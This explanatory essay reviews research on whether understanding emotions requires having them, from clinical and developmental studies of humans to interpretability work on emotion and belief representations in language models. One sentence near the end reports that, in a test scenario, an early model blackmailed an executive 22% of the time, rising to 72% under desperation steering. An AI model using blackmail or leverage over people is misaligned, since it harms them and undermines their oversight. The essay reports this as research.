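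The newest study tries to explain why the results conflict. Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues (2026), in *Facial palsy reveals the sensorimotor contribution to facial-emotion recognition*, tested 15 people with Möbius syndrome and 19 whose faces became paralysed later in life. A physiotherapist who did not know their scores graded how much each could still move. Participants then watched clips of actors making textbook expressions and of other people whose spontaneous expressions were harder to read. Neither group was less accurate than its controls on average. Within the groups, however, people who could move their faces more tended to recognise more expressions:

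| Correlation between facial movement and accuracy | Clear expressions | Ambiguous expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed from birth | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Paralysed later | 0.41 (not statistically significant) | 0.60 |

Sessa and colleagues suggest that moving one's own face early in life helps train the visual system. Adults can then recognise clear expressions by sight and use their own facial movements only when an expression is ambiguous. People whose faces have been paralysed from birth would have missed this training, so their lack of facial movement would affect how they recognise even clear expressions.

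This is a plausible reconciliation, but the numbers don't fit it well. The researchers projected that someone with Möbius syndrome and severe paralysis would recognise 40% of the ambiguous expressions, and someone with mild paralysis 69%. Yet the 117 unaffected adults they tested online averaged 55%. The comparison is rough, but if movement helps, it is hard to see why people with mild paralysis should outperform people with none. The correlations are also imprecise, because they are based on 15 and 19 participants. The researchers did rule out several other explanations, including depression, autistic traits and a general difficulty with faces.

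Experiments on people without paralysis have not settled the matter either. In some, volunteers who were prevented from copying a face, for instance by biting on a pen, became worse at recognising expressions. *Inducing a Concurrent Motor Load Reduces Categorization Precision for Facial Expressions* (Ipser and Cook, 2016) lists several experiments in which preventing mimicry made no difference, and one in which people with a stiffening gel on their faces did better than those with gel on their arms. Sessa and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found practically no relation between how much people spontaneously mimic expressions and how well they recognise them.

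All of these experiments are about muscles and movement. The success of people with Möbius syndrome counts against the idea that people must copy a face to read it. But people with Möbius syndrome have emotions, so their success does not show that someone could recognise joy without ever having felt it.

### What happened to mirror neurons

Many people first heard of simulation through mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Vittorio Gallese and Giacomo Rizzolatti found them in monkeys in Parma in 1991, and for a while people used them to explain empathy, autism and theory of mind. Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024) recounts how the field then spent a decade recovering from the hype.

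Humans do have mirror neurons. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, recordings from surgical patients found single neurons that were active both when the patients grasped something or made a facial expression and when they watched someone else do so. There is less support for the larger claims about what these cells do. *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (Heyes and Catmur, 2022) concludes that the brain areas containing them help identify simple features of an action, such as the type of grip, but don't help work out what the person intends. One difficulty is that people can make the same movement for many reasons. Dan might look down at his plate because he is ashamed, or because he has dropped a pea. Defenders reply that people move slightly differently depending on what they intend, and that observers can use these differences. The theory that faulty mirror neurons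 cause autism has little consistent support.

### What this means for a machine without feelings

Even if people read faces partly by simulating them, it doesn't follow that a machine must. Vannuscorps and colleagues make this point with an example from hearing. Watching a speaker's lips changes what people hear, but nobody concludes that understanding speech requires sight. The published reviews of their study add that people can learn to tell thousands of bird species apart without simulating a bird.

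Brain damage is also a poor guide to what a differently built system needs. N.K.'s brain may have relied on the insula to recognise disgust, and an adult who loses something he relies on will struggle even if other methods exist. People who never had the usual method may develop a different one. *Degenerate pathway for processing smile and other emotional expressions*, a study of brain activity in people with Möbius syndrome, suggests that they process facial expressions through different pathways. A machine that learns about people without having emotions is more like people with Möbius syndrome than like N.K., because it never relied on emotions.

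These cases also give only limited support to the view that machines can manage without feelings. S.M. lacked fear of most outside threats, but she had other emotions, a body and a lifetime of dealing with people, and any of these may have helped her learn what fear is. Nobody in these studies lacked emotion altogether. The studies show that people can get by without particular human capacities, but they don't show that a system could get by with none of them.

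Most of the evidence also concerns faces, and emotions such as fear and disgust that have fairly distinctive facial expressions. A system that reads a written account of Dan's evening has no face to copy, only the lie, the remark about the test and the early exit. If Saxe and Houlihan are right, people also rely mostly on information like this to tell shame from anger. Studies of paralysed faces cannot show whether people need high-level simulation to use that information. A machine that reliably recognised shame from such accounts would be better evidence, but researchers would still have to examine its internal workings, because training on human writing might have taught it something like simulation.

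## What do people know of experiences they have never had?

A language model has to learn about every human experience second-hand. Some people learn about one particular experience this way. People born blind hear others talk about colour all their lives, and people born unable to feel pain have often seen and heard others get hurt. Researchers can compare what these people know with what everyone else knows to measure how much indirect data can teach.

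Long before anyone tested the idea, John Locke thought that no amount of explanation would give a blind person an understanding of colour. He thought such a person might learn to call marigolds "yellow" and still believe that the word referred to how the flowers feel to the touch.

### Colour without sight

In a 1985 book, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl called Kelli. At four, she knew that physical things have colours but ideas don't, and that people perceive colours only with their eyes. She knew that grass is green, milk is white and her dog was golden. She had also worked out her own use of "look". When someone told her to look up, she kept her head still and reached upwards with her hands.

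Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested such knowledge in more detail. They asked 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. A second sighted group, of 35, took some of the other tests online. The researchers also measured how easily sighted people could describe each feature, using an index that is higher when people need few words and agree on them.

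| Feature | Match between blind and sighted sortings (correlation) | How easily sighted people described it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did best on shape, which sighted people described at length and inconsistently, and worst on colour, which sighted people described in a word or two. We would expect the reverse if blind people had mostly memorised what sighted people told them.

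Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds, and that birds have wings and feathers, can infer that robins have them too. Colour is hard to work out this way, since polar bears, swans and sheep have little in common except being white. The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them answered that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differs most in shape from the other two, most sighted participants picked the parrot, but most blind participants picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

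Locke had another explanation for a gap between shape and colour. Blind people have felt shapes with their hands, so they understand "round" as anyone does, but they have never had the experience that "white" names. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot fully rule out this explanation.

A follow-up in 2021 compared 20 blind and 20 sighted adults on colour alone. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while all of the sighted ones did. Yet the two groups agreed on how likely two objects of the same kind are to share a colour. Both thought that two bananas probably match, and that two stop signs are more likely to match than two cars. According to the British Psychological Society, blind participants made similar inferences even about objects they had never heard of, using only the category. Marina Bedny, who led the research, concludes in the National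 Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way as Sighted People* (2021) that conversation conveys an understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts, which is the reverse of what Locke expected.

Blind people seem to rely less than sighted people on some of what they know about colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to group them. People also tend to associate colours with weight, judging red heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found the same association in people who had been blind since early life, but it was weaker.

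It is still debatable whether blind people infer so much. Some researchers think they could pick up this knowledge from which words occur together, since "yellow" and "ripe" both turn up near "banana". In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of reasoning by asking 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups gave more colours to objects that benefit from being colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, than to objects like an instruction manual. The blind and sighted groups' estimates for individual objects correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.72 between two groups of sighted people. Asked why a book of fairy tales would have many colours, one sighted participant mentioned the copies at home, while a blind participant said that colours catch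 a child's attention.

The explanations suggest that people inferred their answers, though people can also invent a reason after they have answered. The estimates alone can't show whether they did, because a text-only version of the language model GPT-4 showed the same preference for colourful fairy tales. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether the model reasoned about what colours are for or drew on its vast memory for text.

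### Judging pain without having felt it

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can burn a hand or break a bone and feel no pain. If people understood pain only by using their own capacity for it, as a strict simulation theory implies, these patients would be bad at judging pain in others.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues ran three tests of how patients who do not feel pain normally judge pain in others. In the first, the patients rated how much various situations would hurt, based on descriptions, and their ratings did not differ from those of people who feel pain normally. In the second, they looked at faces and judged whether the person was in pain, and they answered much as others did. In the third, they watched video clips of painful accidents with no visible faces or audible cries. Their pain ratings were lower and more variable than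 other people's, and they found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

One plausible explanation is that the patients had learned from conversation how much a typical burn or fracture hurts, and could judge from a person's face how that person was taking it. The silent clips gave them neither kind of information, so they had to judge by sight a particular injury that nobody had described to them. Blind people's knowledge of animals is similar, in that they get the broad categories right but lack the detail within them.

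Some patients did much better than others. Those who scored higher for emotional empathy, meaning they said they were easily moved by other people's feelings, gave higher estimates of pain. The researchers found no such relation among people who could feel pain, who may not need to make the same effort.

In 2009, Danziger and two colleagues scanned patients' brains while the patients watched others in pain. They had expected less activity than usual in the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, according to a quotation in ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009). These two areas respond both when people are hurt and when they see someone else hurt. Contrary to the prediction, *Walking a fine line* reports that both areas responded in patients and controls. The British Psychological Society adds that, in the patients only, higher empathy scores went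 with more activity in areas that people use to take another's perspective. Danziger and colleagues suggested that the patients were compensating in this way for a sensation they could not simulate.

The scans don't show that the patients felt anything like pain, because the insula and the cingulate cortex respond to many unpleasant or important events. Watching an accident is such an event even for someone who wouldn't feel pain in one. The behaviour in the first study is better evidence, and it shows that people can learn a good deal about pain indirectly but underestimate it when the person who is hurt gives no sign.

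Like the patients, who cannot feel pain, most people sometimes have to understand an experience they have never had. The researcher Marco Loggia, commenting on the scans in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, asked how a man can understand menstrual pain.

### Passing as an insider

The sociologist Harry Collins spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. He didn't build detectors or analyse their data, but he learned to discuss the physics competently. He and his colleague Robert Evans named this ability "interactional expertise", which means mastering a community's language through long conversation with its members, without learning to do what they do. In 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine researchers in the field compared the answers.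 Seven of the researchers could not tell who was the physicist, and the other two chose Collins.

To test the idea more widely, Collins and Evans used the Imitation Game, the party game on which Alan Turing based his test for machines. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) explains that a judge puts open-ended questions to two hidden people, one who has the full expertise and one who has only talked with people who do, and tries to tell them apart. In the best-known version, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and judges with normal colour vision could not pick them out.

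The game does not seem to have been so easy that players could pass on fluency alone. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that judges could identify players who had not been immersed in the relevant talk. For example, they could identify people who only pretended to have perfect pitch, since few of these players had spent much time listening to people who have it.

Later games with blind people support the same explanation. Blind players passed as sighted much more often than sighted players passed as blind. Blind people hear sighted people talk every day, but hardly any sighted people have spent years listening to blind people talk about their lives. Any sighted person can shut their eyes for an hour, but in these games such brief experience helped less than long exposure to talk.

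The philosophers Evan Selinger and Hubert Dreyfus object that Collins overlooks what his talkers' bodies contribute. Part of the dispute is about Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was sixty when Sacks met her, had been born blind with cerebral palsy, and could not use her hands, but she spoke eloquently and knew a great deal, mostly from books others had read to her. Collins takes her as evidence that an individual needs very little body to learn a language. Dreyfus replies that she still had a body, with an inside and an outside, which other people moved around the world. She also had physical and emotional feelings, so he argues that she could partly share the way others live.

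Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, accepts that a language depends on the kind of bodies its speakers have. People without eyes would never have invented colour words. But he argues that once a community has the words, one member can learn them without having the kind of body that gave rise to them.

The Imitation Game supports this for a missing sense. It can't show what would happen without a body, because every player had one. Collins's critics, including Rodrigo Ribeiro, who had worked on the original experiments, question how much people can learn from talk without practice. Collins and Evans (2016) defend their view against Ribeiro's later criticism in *A thousand words is worth a picture*.

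The results show less about understanding people than the word "expertise" suggests. A colour-blind player who fools the judge has used colour words correctly in conversation. He still can't tell a green wire from a red one by sight, and the judge's verdict doesn't settle whether he knows what red looks like.

### Learning that other people can be wrong

The blind participants and the pain patients had grown up with a full language. In Nicaragua, psychologists could study adults who had spent their lives among other people but had few words for what goes on in the mind.

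Most deaf Nicaraguans had no shared sign language until the late 1970s, when a school in Managua brought deaf children together and the children created one. The first version had few signs for thinking and knowing, and younger pupils later developed it into a much richer language. Many of the first pupils still used the early version as adults.

Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested both generations in *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009). One task, described in Scientific American, was a picture story in which two boys put a toy under a bed, one boy leaves, and the other moves the toy. To choose the picture that completed the story, participants had to realise that the boy who left would look under the bed. Most children can do this by the age of four or five. The older signers, who rarely used signs for mental states, generally failed, although they had been dealing with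 people for more than twenty years.

Two years later, Pyers and Senghas tested most of them again. Tager-Flusberg (2011), in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, reports that many of the older signers had picked up signs for mental states from the younger ones and could now pass. This change is the strongest part of the evidence, because the older signers had already had many years of ordinary social life. Two more would hardly have made the difference, so the new language probably did.

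In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four deaf homesigners, adults who had never joined a signing community and communicated with their families through gestures of their own. The experimenters first fooled each participant with a plate that seemed to hold the most biscuits but held fakes, and with a matchbox that contained a key. Then a newcomer arrived, and the participant could earn money by predicting what the newcomer would choose.

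All four homesigners predicted in both tasks that the newcomer would act on the truth, although they had just made the same mistakes themselves. Having held a false belief was evidently not enough for them to attribute one to somebody else. Three of six Nicaraguan signers answered the biscuit task correctly, as did four of eight hearing adults who had spoken Spanish all their lives but had almost no schooling. Fewer people in each of these two groups answered the matchbox task correctly.

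The Spanish speakers' results make this harder to interpret, because some of them failed despite having a full language. Schooling or familiarity with tests may therefore matter too. The samples are also so small that if each homesigner had the same even chance of passing the biscuit task as the Spanish speakers, all four would still fail about one time in sixteen. Five of the six signers had taken the test ten years earlier and had not improved since, which fits poorly with the improvement that Pyers and Senghas saw.

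Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, thinks that such tests make deaf people look less socially capable than they are. Homesigners get a person's attention before they gesture, watch whether the person understands, and try again differently if not. This suggests they know that other people might lack information. Tager-Flusberg likewise points out that although the older signers chose the wrong picture, nobody had used their eye movements to check whether they expected the boy to look in the wrong place.

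The Nicaraguan studies suggest that talk about minds helps people reason explicitly about who believes what, though they don't show that people without mental-state words are unaware of other minds. Amir needs this explicit reasoning to see that Carla is lying. Indirect data seem to contribute something to it that years of direct social experience did not reliably supply.

### What Mary didn't know

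None of these tests measures whether someone knows what an experience is like. The philosopher Frank Jackson isolated that question in 1982 with a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they see a ripe tomato and what they then say. When she leaves the room and sees something red, it seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts, although he later changed his mind.

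Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognise red, rather than learning a new fact. Lectures could not have given her these abilities, just as they can't teach someone to ride a bicycle, but it doesn't follow that they left out any information.

Critics of this reply argue that Mary knows what it is like to see a particular shade of red while she is looking at it, but an hour later may be unable to imagine that exact shade or tell it apart from similar ones. If so, knowing what it is like can't simply be the ability to do those things. Other philosophers take a middle position and hold that Mary learns no new fact but comes to think of an old one in a new way.

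Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist who saw no colours at all, was close to a real Mary. He wrote that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour did not help him understand what colours really are.

Mary could already predict everything people say and do about red before she left the room, because Jackson stipulates that she knows all the physical facts. Someone who knows that much doesn't need whatever Mary gains by seeing red to make those predictions. Real learners know far less. If Ruth doesn't know enough about Dan to infer how he feels, being able to imagine being caught in a lie may help her work it out. On the ability view, direct experience could therefore help a person or a machine predict people without being strictly necessary.

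In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul writes that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and that some also change what they care about. Having a first child may do both. People often make major choices by imagining each future and picking the one they prefer. Paul argues that this can't work for the choice to have a first child, because people don't know what being a parent will be like for them, and becoming one will change their preferences.

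Someone deciding whether to have a child can ask parents. Paul thinks that their reports can tell her how people generally fare, but that if she decides on this basis alone, she sets aside her own point of view on her life. This is a serious worry for the person choosing, but it matters less to someone else who wants to predict how she will feel. For such predictions, testimony can be more accurate than imagination. In 2009, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a man. Those who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him predicted more accurately than those who had seen his photograph and profile.

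### Filling one gap from the rest of a life

David Hume accepted that a person who had seen every shade of blue except one might be able to imagine the missing shade from those on either side. The people in these studies also had related experiences to work from. Adults born blind have handled round and furry things. Colour-blind people usually see some colours, and all those who took part in the Imitation Game could see light and dark. Patients who have never felt a burn have still been frightened, sad or sick, and those who responded most strongly to other people's feelings judged pain best. Even the homesigners, who had the least language, had families, friends and work.

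This makes it risky to combine the cases, as it was with the studies of brain damage and facial paralysis. A person who has never been slandered can draw on memories of being embarrassed or treated unfairly to imagine Joan's humiliation. A system that had never felt anything could draw only on what people who had felt these things wrote about them.

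## What does a language model represent when it reads about feelings?

Researchers can examine what a language model has learned from such writing more directly than what a person knows. They can record every number the network computes while it processes a sentence, change some of those numbers and see what happens to the reply. Several teams have done this for emotions and beliefs.

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called its internal activity, for every word or piece of a word. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts correspond to directions in that space. A direction that corresponds to an emotion is called an emotion vector. The further the activity at a word lies along the anger vector, the more strongly the model represents anger there.

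### How to find an emotion vector

The study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic is the most detailed so far. They began with 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "afraid", "envious" and "humiliated". For each word, they had the model write short stories about a character who felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as two colleagues being up for the same promotion. They banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story about envy had to convey it through what the character did, said, thought and felt in their body.

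The researchers then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activity from about the fiftieth word, by which point the emotion should have become apparent. They computed the vector for envy by averaging this activity over the 1,200 stories about envy and subtracting the average for all 171 emotions. The averaging cancels out most of what is peculiar to any one story, and the subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as narrative form.

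The emotion vectors could still include something unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers also recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues, such as requests for help with code. They found the directions in which this activity varied most, taking enough of them to account for half of its variation, and removed them from the emotion vectors. Their main results also held without this step.

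Claude wrote the stories, so the vectors might have captured only patterns in its storytelling. The researchers therefore tested them on a large collection of other documents, and each vector was most active on passages that conveyed the corresponding emotion. The vectors also affect which words the model is likely to write next. The "sad" vector, for example, makes "grief", "tears" and "lonely" more likely.

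Other teams have found similar directions in models that anyone can download. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied a version of Llama small enough to run on an ordinary computer. They extracted vectors for six emotions and added them to the model's activity while it responded to new situations. The model expressed the intended emotion 91% of the time, although its instructions didn't mention emotion. Switching off two to four well-chosen units in each layer sharply weakened the emotion signal, and switching off many more made little further difference. *Emotions Where Art Thou* reports that emotion directions found with artificial sentences carry over to eight real datasets in five languages.

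### Meaning or wording?

To test whether emotion vectors respond to alarming situations or just to alarming words, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote sets of messages that were identical except for a number. In one set, a user has taken the painkiller Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose changes. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

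In another version, the user has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, says they feel great and have no more pain, and asks for help getting more. Early layers show no clear difference between the two messages. In later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger dose, even while the model is still processing the user's cheerful words. Nobody in the conversation is terrified, so the vector seems to represent that terror is relevant to the situation, even if no one feels it.

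Later layers also reflect negation. When a user denies feeling an emotion, the vector for that emotion is active in the earlier layers but almost inactive in the later ones.

The vectors are arranged much as psychologists would expect, with fear near anxiety and sadness near grief. They differ most along a direction that runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and next most along one that separates intense emotions from quiet ones. These directions roughly match valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal, the two scales of core affect in psychology. For 45 emotion words that people had rated in an earlier study, the vectors' positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal.

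The researchers did not find this surprising, and simpler systems show something similar. Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings*, tested twelve text encoders, programs that turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. They used these numbers to predict how people had rated words for valence, arousal and dominance (a sense of control). The best encoder accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the ratings, and one of the smallest for 60%. They kept groups of related words, such as "calm" and "peaceful", together in either the training or the test data, so the predictions did not depend just on looking up near-synonyms.

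Emotion is not a special case. According to *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, models trained only on text also develop geometric structure for colour, pitch and taste. This gives little reason to think that they can taste anything. The adults born blind who knew how colours work had also learned about them without seeing them.

The match with human ratings is also a coarse test. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) points out that valence and arousal can't distinguish many emotions that feel similarly good or bad. Shame and guilt are both unpleasant, but shame is about oneself and guilt is about something one did. The two main directions account for only about 41% of the variation among Claude's vectors. The remaining variation may well include such distinctions, but the comparison didn't test them.

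### Whose emotion is it?

To advise Amir, a system has to keep Carla's resentment separate from Joan's humiliation. Sofroniew and colleagues used 16 short texts to test whether a model can do this. In each text, one person feels one emotion, another feels a different one, and a later sentence mentions both people again. Suppose a woman's friend is calm but her brother is furious. When the text mentions the friend again, even just as "her", the "calm" vector becomes active again in the later layers, while the "furious" vector stays low. The model has attached each emotion to the right person and retrieves it when that person is mentioned.

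Conversation complicates this because each speaker must consider the other's mood. The researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and chose each speaker's emotion at random, so an excited human might be talking to a melancholy assistant. They then computed a separate set of vectors for each combination of who was speaking and whose emotion the vectors represented.

| | During the human's turn | During the assistant's turn |
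|---|---|---|
| Vectors for the human's emotion | present speaker | other speaker |
| Vectors for the assistant's emotion | other speaker | present speaker |

The model's "present speaker" vectors were nearly the same whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and the same was true of its "other speaker" vectors. Each emotion's present-speaker and other-speaker vectors were almost orthogonal (at right angles), so activity along one gives very little information about activity along the other. This lets the model represent a calm speaker and a furious listener at the same time without blending them. The emotions are arranged in much the same way in both sets.

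The results were similar when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with the names of two generic characters. The model therefore seems to reuse the same two sets for any pair of speakers, and each speaker's emotion moves from one set to the other when the turn changes. Sofroniew and colleagues can't rule out that the assistant also has representations of its own that they didn't find.

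The other-speaker vectors also contain some information about how the present speaker might react, so they don't represent only the other person's feelings. A related test used messages that call for a reply in a different mood. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing. Across eight such messages, the emotions active at the end of the message barely correlated (0.11) with those active just before the reply. The emotions active just before the reply predicted its emotional tone well, with a correlation of 0.87. In every case, the "loving" vector became more active just before the reply, including when the user had called the assistant's last answer useless.

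### No lasting mood was found

Emotion vectors mostly represent whatever emotion matters for the current phrase or the next one. A person's mood lasts longer, so someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. When Claude writes a story, the vectors represent the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's when the story ends.

The researchers also searched for a more lasting state. They generated dialogues that began by describing how a character felt, after which the character expressed the emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. They then used a classifier, a program trained to sort examples into categories, to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt from the model's activity. Guessing would have been right 7% of the time. The classifier was right 39% of the time when the conversation was about a neutral topic, and between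 71% and 83% of the time in the other conditions, even when the character hid the emotion.

On ordinary documents, the classifier responded most strongly to passages with little recognisable emotion. It had probably learned to detect quirks of the generated dialogues rather than a lasting state.

A lasting state might still exist in a form that this kind of classifier can't detect, but a language model may not need one. A mechanism called attention lets the model use what it computed for earlier words whenever it processes a new one, so it can look up Carla's resentment when her name appears without keeping it active in between. This is compatible with the theorems about memory, since a model that can look back over the whole conversation retains the information that distinguishes one history from another.

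Researchers can also find some information about how things are going in a story without searching for a particular emotion. Goodfire's *The shape of stories inside neural networks* describes taking a snapshot of a model's activity at the end of every sentence in a story, and the snapshots followed the story's rises and falls.

### The effect on what the model chooses

A model could represent emotion without the representation affecting its behavior. To test whether the emotion vectors affect what Claude does, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked Claude to choose one from every possible pair. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players by who beats whom. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, putting data into tables scored 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

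Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to have lower ones (−0.74). To test whether the vectors cause the preferences, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activity. They did this while the model processed the descriptions of only half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that was evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time after the first change and about 15% after the second. Across the 35 vectors the researchers tried, those that correlated more strongly with preference also had larger effects when added.

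This is good evidence that the vectors influence choices, but the researchers added them at half the typical strength of the model's total activity, which is a large change. They also added them to the descriptions of the activities, so part of the effect may come from making an activity sound more hostile rather than from changing how the model responds to hostility.

The vectors also affect harmful behaviour. In one test scenario, an early version of the model blackmailed an executive 22% of the time, and steering it towards desperation raised that to 72%.

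### How a model keeps track of who knows what

To understand Amir's message, the system must also track beliefs, since Carla is lying only if she knows the figures are sound. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how models do this in very simple stories. The researchers mainly studied a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters and checked the results in two other models.

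In a typical story, Ben fills a bottle with beer in a busy restaurant, and then Mia fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" if asked what Mia believes is in the cup, and "unknown" if asked what Ben believes is in it.

The model seems to number the characters, containers and drinks in the order they appear. At the word "coffee", it stores that this is the second drink and belongs with the second person and the second container. When asked about Mia and the cup, the model uses their numbers to look back and find the matching drink's number, then looks back again to find which drink has that number. Prakash and colleagues call these steps lookbacks.

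The researchers tested this explanation by copying the model's activity at the last word before the answer from a second story into the first. In the second story, Mia comes first and fills her cup with tea. When they copied the activity from a late layer, the model answered "tea", so that activity must already have contained the answer. When they copied it from a middle layer, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. This makes sense if the activity at that stage meant "the first drink in the story", which is tea in the second story but beer in the first.

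Suppose the first story adds that Ben can see what Mia does. The model then needs to attribute some of Mia's knowledge to Ben. It seems to attach a marker to the sentence about who can see whom, and to look back at the marker when it processes the question. When researchers copied this marker, and the activity that refers to it, from a story in which Ben can see Mia into one in which he can't, the answer about his belief changed from "unknown" to the drink in the cup. They couldn't establish exactly what information the model retrieves, because each story had only two characters, but they think it identifies Mia, whose actions the model can then look up.

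The experiments used only stories that the models answered correctly, so they show how belief tracking works when it succeeds but don't measure how often it succeeds. Real cases also require more inference. Amir mentions that Carla was in the room without saying that she could see the figures, so the model has to work out what she must have learned there. The same mechanism also appeared in a second set of stories, made for testing theory of mind, but these are still short and artificial.

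With both emotions and beliefs, the model seems to leave information where it came up in the text and retrieve it when the person becomes relevant again. But these studies examined emotions and beliefs separately. To infer that Carla is lying out of resentment, a model would have to combine the two.

### Sorting video clips by emotion

The evidence so far comes from models reading text. Changde Du, Yizhuo Lu and their colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences also studied a model that can watch video. Their study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Xinhua's *Researchers find multimodal large language models spontaneously form human-like "emotion maps"* (2026).

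*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) infers how two models organise emotions from their judgements of 2,180 short clips that evoke different emotions, without looking inside the models. In each trial, a model had to pick which of three clips differed most in emotional effect from the other two. A text-only Llama model made over 5.5 million such judgements from written descriptions, and a Qwen model made 7.1 million from the clips themselves. For each model, thirty numbers per clip were enough to predict these choices.

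Clips that people associated with the same emotion ended up close together, with gradual transitions between groups, such as from amusement to fear as clips became less pleasant. A simple program was given a clip's thirty numbers and three guesses at which of 34 emotions people most associated with the clip. It was right about 72% of the time with the text-only model's numbers and 70% with the video model's. Seeing the clips therefore gave the video model no advantage on this measure, though that model did make some finer distinctions, such as between romance and sexual desire.

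When the researchers compared the models with brain scans of five people who had watched the same clips, the video model's thirty numbers matched the viewers' brain activity more closely than the text-only model's did. *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion*, by Du, Lu and colleagues, reports that in the final study, the video model's map also predicted activity in brain regions involved in social understanding as well as or better than people's own ratings of the clips did.

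The video model's advantage doesn't by itself show that seeing the world matters for representing emotion as brains do, although the researchers interpreted it that way in the earlier version. The video model was given the clips that the viewers watched, while the text-only model was given only descriptions of them. The models also came from different companies and differed in more than vision. The later version compares the video model's map with measures of the objects, motion and general meaning in the clips. The map matched activity in higher brain regions better than the visual measures did, so it probably reflects more than what the clips looked like.

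The claim that the models form their map "spontaneously" also needs qualification. Asking for comparisons prevents a model from simply reciting a label, but both models had already learned from enormous amounts of human writing about emotion. A match with brain activity shows that the model and the brain group the clips in similar ways, but not that they do so by similar means. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a neuroscience group's commentary on Anthropic's study, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

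### Is this only a record of what people wrote?

One objection is that this human-like structure comes from human text and has nothing to do with any affect of the model's own. There is good evidence for the first part. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude with its pretrained version, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, and found much the same emotion vectors active in both. Post-training mainly changed how strongly the vectors responded, making those such as "brooding" and "reflective" more active and those such as "playful" and "spiteful" less so.

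The models also seem to have learned human errors. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* finds that models systematically misidentify emotions when they take on personas from underrepresented groups, and reports striking parallels in studies of people.

A system that learned our writing well would have this human-like geometry whether or not it felt anything, so the geometry doesn't show that the system has human-like feelings. But a representation's origin doesn't determine its effects. Sofroniew and colleagues reply to those who call this "just" character simulation that the assistant is itself a character the model plays. What the model has learned about characters' emotions can therefore affect what the assistant does, and the steering experiments show that it does.

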